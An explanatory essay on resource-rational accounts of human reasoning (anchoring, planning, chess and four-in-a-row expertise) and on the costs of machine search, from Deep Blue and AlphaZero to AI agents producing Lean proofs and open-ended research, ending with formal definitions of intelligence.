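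The argument depends on having something else to do with the time saved. A shopper has other things to buy, but a patient choosing whether to have an operation decides once and gains no further decisions by thinking faster. If stakes matter in this way, people should sample more when more depends on the answer. Experiments where one option pays off more often than the other give some support for this. People offered small rewards tend to choose each option in proportion to how often it pays off, as they would if they drew one sample per decision. Lieder and Griffiths report that with larger rewards people move towards always choosing the better option.

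### Anchoring

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune for participants. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and those who saw 65 gave 45%. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they have just seen, the anchor, but adjust it too little.

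*Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, 2012) compares people's adjustment of an initial guess with a statistical algorithm. The algorithm also begins with a guess, then repeatedly proposes a change and accepts or rejects it depending on how plausible the new value is. After enough steps, the starting point no longer affects the result. Before then, in a phase statisticians call burn-in, the results are biased towards the starting point but can be accurate enough to act on. Each step takes time and later steps improve the result less, so the best strategy may be to stop while some bias remains.

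Suppose a person starts from an anchor 20 units from the truth, and each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining error. The seventh adjustment removes about 1.05 units and the eighth about 0.84. If the person loses one point for each unit of error and one for each adjustment, they should stop after seven, with an error of about 4.2 units. If they lose two points for each adjustment, they should stop after four, with an error of about 8.2. People don't know how far off they are, so they have to settle on a number of adjustments that usually works well, and their remaining error is then larger the further the anchor was from the truth.

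The theory therefore predicts that people will adjust less when they lose more by taking time, and more when they lose more by being wrong. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this with a game about buses. Participants saw when a bus had left on ten earlier days, then predicted when a passenger who had just reached the stop would board. Each prediction was worth up to 100 points, which counted towards a small cash bonus. In some rounds participants lost 30 points for every second they took, in others 10 points for every unit of error, and in the rest they lost points for both or for neither.

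In the first experiment, participants chose their own starting guess, which Lieder and colleagues inferred from the pattern of answers. In the second, participants first said whether the passenger would leave before or after a particular time, which served as the anchor. After exclusions, 24 people took part in the first and 43 in the second. The table shows how much of the distance from the starting guess to the right answer participants covered on average.

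| Cost of time | Cost of error | Own starting guess | Supplied anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| None | None | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| High | High | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| High | None | 19.6% | 24.5% |

As predicted, people moved furthest from the anchor when they lost points only for errors, and least when they lost points only for time. They also predicted longer delays after a late anchor (12.1 minutes on average) than after an early one (10.0 minutes). The size of the effects is less certain. For the second experiment, the paper's text gives a 3 percentage point increase in adjustment from penalising errors, while the averages in the table above imply about 11.

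These experiments show that people respond to costs in the right direction, but they can't show that people adjust by the right amount. The departure times were drawn at random, so even someone who knew the distribution perfectly would have guessed near the middle and fallen short on days when the bus left unusually early or late. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from this randomness and not from anchoring. The randomness can't explain the differences between conditions, though, because the buses were equally unpredictable in all of them. Lieder and colleagues also point out that with only two levels of each cost, they could not tell whether people adjust gradually or just switch between a fast and a slow way of estimating.

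*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* uses the same model to explain ten known anchoring effects, and Lieder (2020) says that work of this kind refutes the view that anchoring shows people to be fundamentally irrational. That claim goes too far, because the model explains why someone who starts at 10 might stop at 25, but not why anyone would start from a number on a wheel of fortune. A listener may sensibly take a number as a hint when someone mentions it, since people usually have a reason for doing so, but Tversky and Kahneman's participants had watched the wheel spin and so had reason to think its number was random.

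### Rare disasters and quick choices

The availability bias is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which leads people to overestimate how often planes crash. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* argues that this bias may be a good use of limited time. Consider a bet that wins $1 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses $10,000 in the other. On average it loses about $9. Someone who imagined five outcomes, sampled according to their real odds, would miss the large loss 99.5% of the time and accept the bet. A person who can imagine only a few outcomes does better to include the worst one and then allow for how unlikely it is. People who don't allow for this enough will refuse good bets as well as bad ones, and may be afraid of flying because they give crashes too much weight.

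The theory can also predict strategies that psychologists had not thought of. Lieder and Griffiths describe a computer method that searched for the best way to choose among several bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, when people had to click to see each payoff. For small stakes and one very likely colour, the method produced a new rule, which looks only at what each bet pays for the likely colour and takes the first bet that pays enough. A later experiment found that people did use the rule, specifically in the situations where the theory favours it.

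### Planning in a spider's web

Planning is harder to study than a single choice because nobody can see which futures a person has considered. *Of Minds and Machines* (Hutson, 2019) describes a computer game that Fred Callaway, then a doctoral student of Griffiths, used to make planning observable. The player guides a spider from the centre of a web to its edge, and each step earns or loses money. Before setting out, the player can click on a step to see its value, but every click has a cost.

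In the first of Callaway's main experiments, a route had three steps, each worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points, and each click required a three-second wait. Callaway's team calculated the highest average score possible with a given number of clicks. Participants scored within 0.92 points of that maximum and 4.94 points above random clicking. In 81.5% of their clicks, they looked further along the route that seemed best so far, compared with 51.7% for random clicking.

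This might have been a habit that happened to suit the game, so the second experiment varied where the large gains and losses were, using a web of four separate five-step paths. When they were all on the first steps, people tended to check several first steps before looking deeper. When they were all on the last steps, people tended to follow one path to its end. When they could be anywhere, people went back to pursuing the most promising path. The calculated optimum accounts for all three patterns, which no single rule does.

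In a third experiment, participants could click on any step in any order, and they departed from the best strategy. When large and small values were spread evenly over the web, they nearly always worked forwards from the spider. They clicked on a step after seeing the one before it 92.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the best strategy. They lost little by this, because planning strictly forwards does almost as well in that web. When the largest values were at the edge, people usually started there instead.

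Real planning is harder than the game, because players know every possible route and the range of values a step can have, while someone planning a career knows neither. Callaway's results support the claim that people use their looks well when they are given the possible routes, but don't show how well people identify those routes themselves.

### How experts plan

A player can also save computation by doing it in advance. In 1973 the psychologist William Chase, working with Simon, showed a chess master, a strong club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each. The master then correctly placed about 16 pieces from memory, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others. The master's advantage came from remembering pieces in larger groups, or chunks, learned over thousands of hours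 of chess.

This result encouraged the view that experts are good mainly because they recognise patterns, and that they don't look many more moves ahead than weaker players. The question is hard to settle with chess, because the game is so complicated that models predicting individual players' moves are difficult to build. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler game, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a row wins. The game still has about 12 quadrillion possible positions, and the participants were new to it.

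Van Opheusden and colleagues' model of a player scores positions by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a gap, and randomly overlooks some of them. It then explores likely continuations and drops the unpromising ones. After fitting the model separately to each of 40 players, the researchers could predict 40.8% of the moves they had held back from the fitting, well above chance. Players also tended to look at the squares that the model considered. The fitted models let the researchers estimate how far ahead each player was planning, how many patterns the player missed, and how well the player judged the patterns' value.

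Van Opheusden and colleagues then had 30 people play over five sessions. The players gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, a measure of playing strength borrowed from chess. A gain of that size is enough to score about 63% against one's earlier self. They attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to missing fewer patterns. The players got slightly worse at judging how much each pattern mattered. In a further study of 1,000 people who had played at least 100 games on a phone app, players again came to plan more deeply and miss fewer patterns. Their judgments of the patterns also improved, having started out worse than those of the laboratory players.

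When 30 people played a board game with 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move, they planned further ahead with more time, but their results did not improve. According to the model, they also missed more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled the benefit of planning further ahead.

In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) treat the study as a contribution to the old debate over pattern recognition and look-ahead, and note that the game is relatively simple. The study does not refute Chase and Simon, because its players were beginners who improved over a few hours, while a chess master has practised for years and may have stored so many patterns that further gains come from elsewhere. The players also got better at seeing patterns on the board. Pattern recognition and look-ahead support each other, since a player who recognises a strong position at a glance can end a line of search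 there.

### When is a bias an error?

Kahneman and Tversky compared people's judgements with the rules of logic, probability and expected payoff, and treated systematic departures as errors. In their best-known problem, from 1983, they described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. About 85% of participants thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. She cannot be, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

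The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disputed this way of judging people's reasoning. "Probable" has several everyday meanings, and far fewer people make the mistake when asked how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. He also argued that a rule can depart from the textbook and still be good if it suits the environment where people use it. Simple rules that ignore most of the information sometimes predict better than elaborate ones, because the elaborate ones fit noise in the data. In such cases a shortcut is better even with unlimited time and computation. Lieder and Griffiths accept this, and regard their theory as a version of Gigerenzer's that also accounts for the time and computation that reasoning takes.

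Keith Stanovich and Richard West examined whether more able students tend to prefer the textbook answers to reasoning tasks. Those students would have no reason to do so if the answers merely reflected the researchers' misreading of the questions. On many of the tasks they did prefer the textbook answer, and Stanovich and West concluded that most people were making real mistakes on those tasks and could learn to do better. On a few tasks the more able students showed no such preference, which suggests that the textbook answers to those may be wrong.

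Resource rationality offers another explanation of the same results. Careful reasoning takes less effort for students with larger working memories, so the textbook answer is worth working out for them and may not be for others. Both groups could then be making the best use of their mental resources. But Stanovich and West also found that, among people of equal ability, those more willing to consider opposing views reasoned better. Limits on computation don't explain that difference, unless open-mindedness also counts as a resource.

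Lieder and Griffiths propose redefining a cognitive bias as a departure from the best use of limited resources, rather than from logic or probability theory. Some mistakes would still count as biases, such as betting on the less likely colour because it is "due", since betting on the likelier colour is just as quick. But the definition relies heavily on knowing how much time and mental effort thinking takes.

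### Costs chosen afterwards

The main objection to the theory is that a researcher can look at the behaviour first and then choose how much time or effort to assume that thinking takes. In the sampling example with 50-second actions, a person who takes one sample per decision looks hasty, because seven would earn more. If the researcher assumes that a sample takes four seconds instead of one, a single sample becomes the best choice and the same person looks rational. Similarly, someone who takes seven samples before a 5-second action seems to waste time if a sample takes one second, but not if it takes a tenth of a second.

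Researchers can choose what to assume about people's beliefs as well as about how much effort thinking takes. If people respond too weakly to the probabilities that an experimenter tells them, they may be making the best decision with a distorted sense of those probabilities, or a poor decision with an accurate sense. The choices could be identical in the two cases, so fitting a model to them would not show which is true. Lieder and Griffiths also say that people can get by with shallow beliefs about subjects such as astronomy, because little in their lives depends on them. With this added assumption, a defender of their approach can explain almost any error as either a sensible way to save effort or too unimportant to matter.

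The journal printed the paper alongside replies from other researchers, several of whom pressed this point. The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev argued that even a long run of successful models could not prove that people use their resources well, which Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge in their response. Wei Ji Ma, who also worked on the four-in-a-row study, and Michael Woodford noted that researchers have no principled way of deciding which limits to assume. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus accused Lieder and Griffiths of picking favorable cases, and argued that many failures of memory do not follow from the brain's capacity.

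Lieder and Griffiths reply that their aim is to find out how the mind works, not to prove people rational. They argue that assuming people use their limited resources well narrows the range of possible mechanisms, and that a mismatch with behaviour is useful because it may reveal an unsuspected limit. They want researchers to measure the time and computation that reasoning takes separately wherever possible, and otherwise to judge a model by whether it predicts behaviour it was not built to explain. They answer Davis and Marcus by arguing that occasional lapses cannot refute a claim about average performance, and that human memory may be better suited to finding one's way and dealing with other people than to ten-digit numbers. They admit that researchers may leave failed models unpublished, although they have seen no sign of it.

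The reply defends the method but weakens the conclusion. If good use of resources is only a working assumption, a model built on it can't also be evidence that people are rational, and Lieder's claim to have refuted irrationality depends on such evidence. Lieder and Griffiths themselves say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

The objection doesn't apply to some of the evidence, which doesn't depend on guessing how much people mind spending time and effort. The bus experiments changed the penalties for time and error and checked which way people's behavior shifted. Callaway's first experiment compared people's scores with the best possible score for the same number of clicks, so the comparison was fair however tiresome a participant found clicking. These tests suggest that people adapt to such penalties and often come close to the best use of a fixed budget, at least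 in simple games. People do worse in some other tests. When they judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, for example, they collect more evidence than the best strategy would, and so lose reward by thinking too long.

### Two standards for a human score

A person's performance can therefore fall short of two standards, that of an ideal reasoner and the best that anyone with the same limits could do. In the sampling example, where each sample is independent evidence, the ideal reasoner would be right almost every time, while a person who takes one sample is right 70% of the time. When each action takes 5 seconds, that person meets the second standard, because no strategy using those samples could earn more per hour. When each action takes 50 seconds, the person earns about 90% of what they would earn by taking seven samples.

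The second standard depends on the machine. A computer that drew the same samples in a thousandth of a second each could take 101 of them before each action, in about a tenth of a second, and almost never be wrong. Stopping after one sample would be a mistake for that computer, although it is the best a person can do when actions take five seconds. But a machine that outscores people by taking more samples does not necessarily use its samples better.

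The right standard depends on what the score is for. A hospital that wants fewer wrong diagnoses should compare doctors and software with the correct diagnosis, since a wrong one doesn't help the patient even if the doctor reasoned as well as a tired brain can. A psychologist who wants to know whether the doctor reasons well should instead compare the doctor with the best reasoning possible under the same limits, which requires measuring how much time and computation the doctor's thinking takes. Lieder and Griffiths suggest applying this second standard to machines as well, through benchmarks that limit a system's computation to what a brain could plausibly use. Such benchmarks would show how well a system reasons with human-like computation, but not everything it can do, because its owner can give it more.

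## How machine search works and what it costs

More computation often lets a machine search further, but the amount needed rises very fast as it looks more moves ahead. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead six half-moves, or three turns by each player, means following 35⁶ lines of play, about 1.8 billion. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so it could have finished them in about nine seconds. Looking ahead twelve half-moves means following 35¹² lines, which would have taken it more than 500 years.

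Chess programs avoid most of this work through alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program has found that move A leaves it a pawn ahead after the opponent's best reply. It then considers move B and finds that the first reply it checks loses its queen. The program can reject B without checking the other 34 replies, because the opponent can already make B worse than A. Pruning doesn't change which move the program chooses. The saving depends on checking the strongest replies first. If the program had started with harmless replies to B, it would have checked many of them before finding the one that wins the queen.

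With the strongest move first every time, looking d half-moves ahead takes only

35^⌈d/2⌉ + 35^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

lines, where the brackets mean rounding d/2 up and down. The table gives the time at Deep Blue's speed.

| Half-moves ahead | Every line | Best possible pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 seconds | under a thousandth of a second |
| 12 | 535 years | 18 seconds |
| 18 | 980 billion years | 9 days |
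| 24 | 2 × 10²¹ years | 1,070 years |

At best, pruning doubles how far ahead a program can look. Real programs do worse because perfect pruning requires trying the strongest move first, and a program that always knew that move would not need to search. Even with perfect pruning, looking two half-moves further multiplies the work by 35, so a machine a thousand times faster can search only about four half-moves further. Even a method that visited each legal position only once could not solve chess, which has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ of them. A billion machines as fast as Deep Blue would need billions of times the age of the universe. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and Jonathan Schaeffer's team needed from 1989 to 2007 to solve it. Any chess program therefore has to leave out nearly all positions, and its strength depends on how well it chooses which ones to leave out.

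### Judgement in place of positions

Deep Blue stopped searching most lines of play long before the end of the game and estimated which side stood better. Its engineers wrote the formula for this estimate by hand, using about 8,000 features of a position, and tuned it with help from grandmasters. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½, with Kasparov winning one game and drawing three. Griffiths credits Kasparov with considering three moves a second, or about 540 in three minutes, while Deep Blue examined 36 billion positions in the same time. Kasparov's sense of which moves deserved attention made up for most of this difference of 67 million to one.

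Go is much harder to search in this way. A player has about 250 legal moves, so six half-moves give some 240 trillion lines, which would take two weeks to search at Deep Blue's speed. Nobody had written a good formula for judging who is winning, either. DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, used neural networks to address both problems in its program AlphaGo. One network learned to predict strong players' moves from 30 million positions. Another learned to estimate the winner from 30 million games that the program played against itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Its developers reported that in an earlier match it had evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

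AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules. Its single network takes in a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. At each position in its search, the program tries the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the average result of the lines the program has tried through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, n is how often the program has tried the move, N is how often it has tried any move from that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. The program has tried move A 80 times with an average result of 0.55, and the network gave A a probability of 0.5. The program has tried move B 4 times with an average of 0.50, and the network gave B a probability of 0.2. A scores 0.61 and B scores 0.90, so the program tries B next. If B still averages 0.50 after 30 tries,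 its score drops to 0.57, and the program goes back to A.

In training, AlphaZero made 800 such tries before each move. DeepMind then adjusted the network to predict both the moves the search had favoured and who had won. The improved network made the next round of search better, which produced better training examples. In chess, the program played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. A person playing one game every waking hour would need about 7,500 years to play that many. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

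AlphaZero looks like a step towards the human way of playing only in that it examined fewer positions than Stockfish. It did far more arithmetic on each position, and DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its practice games.

A network can also play without looking ahead. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that came between AlphaGo and AlphaZero, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The lower rating is slightly below that of the first AlphaGo to beat a professional. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a chess network that judges each legal move once and plays the one it rates highest. It reached a blitz rating of 2,895 on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. But its training relied on search done before the game. The network learned from 15 billion Stockfish estimates, each of which took a twentieth of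 a second of search, or about 24 years in total on a single processor. A grandmaster's quick moves similarly draw on years of slow analysis.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision kept building human knowledge into their systems. This helped for a while, but general methods that could use more computation then overtook those systems. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows.

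The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a few days later that these systems still relied on human ingenuity. People designed the networks that learned to label photographs so that they could recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. People also collect and label the examples, and the extra computation takes money and energy. AlphaZero partly supports both arguments. Nobody taught it chess strategy, as Sutton's argument would predict. But DeepMind's staff gave it the rules, which provided a perfect simulator and an indisputable result at the end of every game. Few other problems come with either, and without them nobody could have run 44 million useful practice games.

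Built-in knowledge can also be the better choice when computation is scarce. ARC-AGI is a series of tests in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program with no neural network that searches for a short rule to fit the examples. Pattern-matchers based on ideas that nearly everyone shares, such as movement and counting, guide the search. The program solved 13.33% of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-2, the second version, at $0.000035 a task. The best commercial result for that version in the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) is 84.6%, at $13.62 a task.

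The commercial system therefore cost about 390,000 times as much for roughly six times the score. The ratio is rough because the two results come from different sets of tasks and the cheaper price covers only processor time. The comparison is broadly consistent with Sutton's claim, which is about what wins as budgets grow. On a tiny fixed budget, hand-coded knowledge still helps a lot. Case and Danger do not want the field to go back to programs without neural networks. When they combined their program with the network that won the 2025 competition, the pair scored 31.53%, while the network had won with 24%.

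### Many attempts and one checker

A language model can try one approach in a long reasoning trace, run into a contradiction and start again, although it has no list of legal moves to work through. Developers can also run many attempts in parallel, or set up agents, which are models that use tools such as a code runner and act on the results.

Suppose that one attempt in a hundred succeeds and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 attempts and over 99% for 500. The right answer is then probably among the attempts, but the system still has to identify it. Choosing the most common answer fails if many of the wrong attempts make the same mistake.

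A checker can pick it out if the checker is good enough. One that accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones will pass about ten of the 500 attempts, of which five are right. If only one attempt in a million succeeds, the same checker passes 10,000 wrong answers for every right one. Harder problems therefore need stricter checkers. They need cheap ones too, because the average cost of a right answer is

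(cost of an attempt + cost of a check) ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds.

If each attempt costs $1 and one in a hundred succeeds, a success costs $101 on average when checking each attempt costs one cent. If an expert has to spend $200 worth of time checking each attempt, a success costs $20,100, and cheaper computation hardly reduces that.

A model needs far fewer attempts if it can check its work part-way. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the model has a one-in-ten chance of getting each step right. It will need about 10²⁰ attempts on average if it can check only finished proofs, but only about 200 attempts at single steps if it can check each step before going on. Mathematicians can now check steps this way with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel goes through every step and rejects any that does not follow.

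A formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows the scale at which machine search can work. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, and in 2024 Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London began a project to write the proof in Lean, which he expected to take years. Anthropic reports that its model Claude, working largely on its own, finished such a proof in 11 days. Claude's code ran to 13 million lines and included proofs of 29,500 smaller theorems leading up to the main one. The checker could catch a mistake in any of these theorems before Claude built on it. People had already found the argument, so Claude was searching for a way to write it that a computer would accept.

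### Two proofs from 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wanted to know since the 1930s whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the answer that the company's agents found: a fluid that starts at rest can break down in this way when a smooth outside force acts on it. Under the official wording of the problem, a proof of this version counts as a solution.

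About 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once and produced the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started. They sent one another 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is around 130 times as much text as someone reads in 70 years at two books a week. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Counting only this problem understates the cost of the search, because the agents wrote about 300 billion tokens on all the problems that OpenAI gave them, and nobody knew beforehand which ones they would solve.

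OpenAI's staff decided where the agents searched. They gave some groups the versions of the problem that require proving that flows stay smooth, and other groups the versions that require proving that flows can break down. They also set easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one of these in about 50 hours, showing that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler result, encouraged different groups to take different approaches, and later passed the most useful ideas between groups. The last two steps matter because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and adding more copies doesn't help them find an approach they all overlook.

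OpenAI launched the effort after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had actually settled a version of the Euler problem. Scientific American traces their approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster had taken it up about a year earlier and worked through the possibilities with Alpöge, using Anthropic's models. In Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this unpublished work. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of the work before its release. It also says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Even on OpenAI's account, the rumour gave the company a reason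 to think that a very expensive search might succeed.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on a single line. It tightly limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge posted a four-page note and the Lean code but no paper. Reading the code's 17 million lines at one line a second would take a person 197 days without sleep.

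The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release, without anyone having to read all of it. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that its final theorem was the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and several separately written checkers had then accepted every step. A computer could not settle one question, whether Mathlib's statement says what Riemann meant, but experts in number theory and in Lean had already reviewed that wording.

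People contributed more than the wording. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge describing how he guided the approach until Claude moved well ahead near the end. In an earlier project, Anthropic had made a broader request for Claude to work on the hypothesis, and Claude produced a lesser result about the Riemann zeta function that extended ideas mathematicians had already published. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then had to work out what was new in it.

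Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. It passed all the checks in Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, one of which took five hours. Shortening a proof is also a search with an easy check, since anyone can delete or rewrite a piece and see whether the kernel still accepts the whole. Explaining a proof has no such check and has gone more slowly. Rubinstein, a number theorist, has written a 265-page draft guide with help from three AI systems. Its main step still relies on thirteen statements that the guide does not prove in ordinary mathematical terms.

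### Work that nobody can check quickly

In these examples, a machine can very easily check whether it has succeeded. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI has improved rapidly on such tasks and that a "growing chasm" separates them from open-ended ones.

Their main evidence is an experiment on AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra money for computing and full access to the web. They handled all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' two papers as conference submissions, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

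Both agents failed with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although they could see how much was left and their instructions encouraged them to spend it. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made and never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded by adding caveats and carrying on in the same direction. They had a fairly good checker but no good way of turning a rejection into a better idea. That step is easy in chess, where rejecting one move leaves 34 others to try.

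The sample is only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and they had spent months on a rival answer of their own. Another run on one of the two questions, with a different model and software, failed in nearly all the same ways. Developers have since released stronger models, so the results reflect AI capability in mid-2026 better than at the end of the year.

In November METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a broader test in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the tests that models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article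 also explains why models might do worse on such tasks. Developers improve models by rewarding correct answers, which works well in coding and mathematics when a computer can mark the answers, but less well when success is hard to define or takes months to show. Easy checking therefore helps a model during training as well as when it is solving a problem.

Others accept the gap but deny that it will last. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, says critics confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. In Todd's view, AI is only a couple of years behind on harder-to-check tasks, and because checking is a matter of degree, the usual training methods still work on those tasks but take longer.

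The results so far are stronger evidence that the gap exists than that it is growing. To show that it is growing, researchers would have to give successive models the same open-ended tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues tested only one generation. Todd's forecast has a different problem. Slow checks increase the time and money that training takes for each lesson learned, as they do for search, and cheaper chips do not lower the price of a good reviewer's time.

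The gap also affects how much one can conclude from test scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that AI can complete at OpenAI and Google with estimates based on benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the figure from work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the figure from Google. Some of the difference may come from the way Naam converts one kind of score into another. But test designers prefer tasks that a computer can mark, whereas in an ordinary office somebody first has to decide what counts as done.

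### How fast the price falls

People who call these results brute force usually have their cost in mind, but the cost of a given result can fall quickly. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored about 88% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the grid puzzles, at an estimated $4,500 a task. A year later, the company's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a task, about 390 times cheaper. Vahdati and colleagues also list Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 93.0% at $1.88 a task.

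They attribute most of the fall in cost to running fewer attempts in parallel. The o3 preview made 1,024 attempts at each task, at about $4.40 an attempt, and GPT-5.2 Pro's answer cost less than three of those attempts. The newer model did as well with much less search, so the 390-fold fall in a year does not mean that computation became 390 times cheaper. AlphaZero similarly matched Stockfish while searching a thousandth as many positions.

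The saving may also be partly due to preparation, because developers knew the format of the puzzles by then and could train on thousands of similar ones. Vahdati and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement reflects better reasoning and how much reflects this preparation. Preparation also moves some of the cost from testing to training, which the price per task doesn't include. Systems can still score low after extensive preparation. The winners of the 2025 competition, which limited computing, needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2, while the best system in the 2024 competition had scored about 55% on ARC-AGI-1.

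The cost of new mathematics may not fall as fast. If the Navier–Stokes search cost $5 million, a 390-fold fall would bring it to about $13,000. But anyone repeating the search today would already know that a breakdown exists and roughly what it looks like, which makes the problem much easier. The first solution costs the most, and a better model lowers that cost only by wasting fewer attempts.

Brute force is a weak lasting objection to what machines can do, because a method that needs 1,024 attempts one year may need three the next. The objection is stronger when it concerns a particular result at a particular time, and readers need to know the number of attempts behind a published score to judge it. Whether a system that wins by trying more possibilities is less intelligent depends on what "intelligent" means. The price per task cannot settle that question, because the same puzzle cost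 $4,500 one year and $1.88 soon after, without becoming any easier for people.

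## Should resources count in the definition of intelligence?

People call someone clever for solving a problem that no one else could, and also for solving an ordinary problem quickly or while new to the subject. The two abilities tend to go together in humans, so people rarely have to choose between them in everyday speech. A machine that makes a thousand attempts at a puzzle can have the first ability without the second, so anyone who writes a formal definition of intelligence has to decide which matters.

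### Results alone

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence by results, as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a rat or a program. On each turn the agent does something, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each turn, the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and a right guess earns a dollar. An agent that notices the coins are biased will change its guess and earn more.

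The intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here μ is one environment and E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that agent π can expect in μ. K(μ) measures how complicated the environment is by the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the total. Suppose one agent expects a reward of 0.9 in a 10-bit environment and 0.1 in a 20-bit one, and another expects the reverse. Across the two, the first agent scores about nine times as high, because the simpler environment counts 1,024 times as much.

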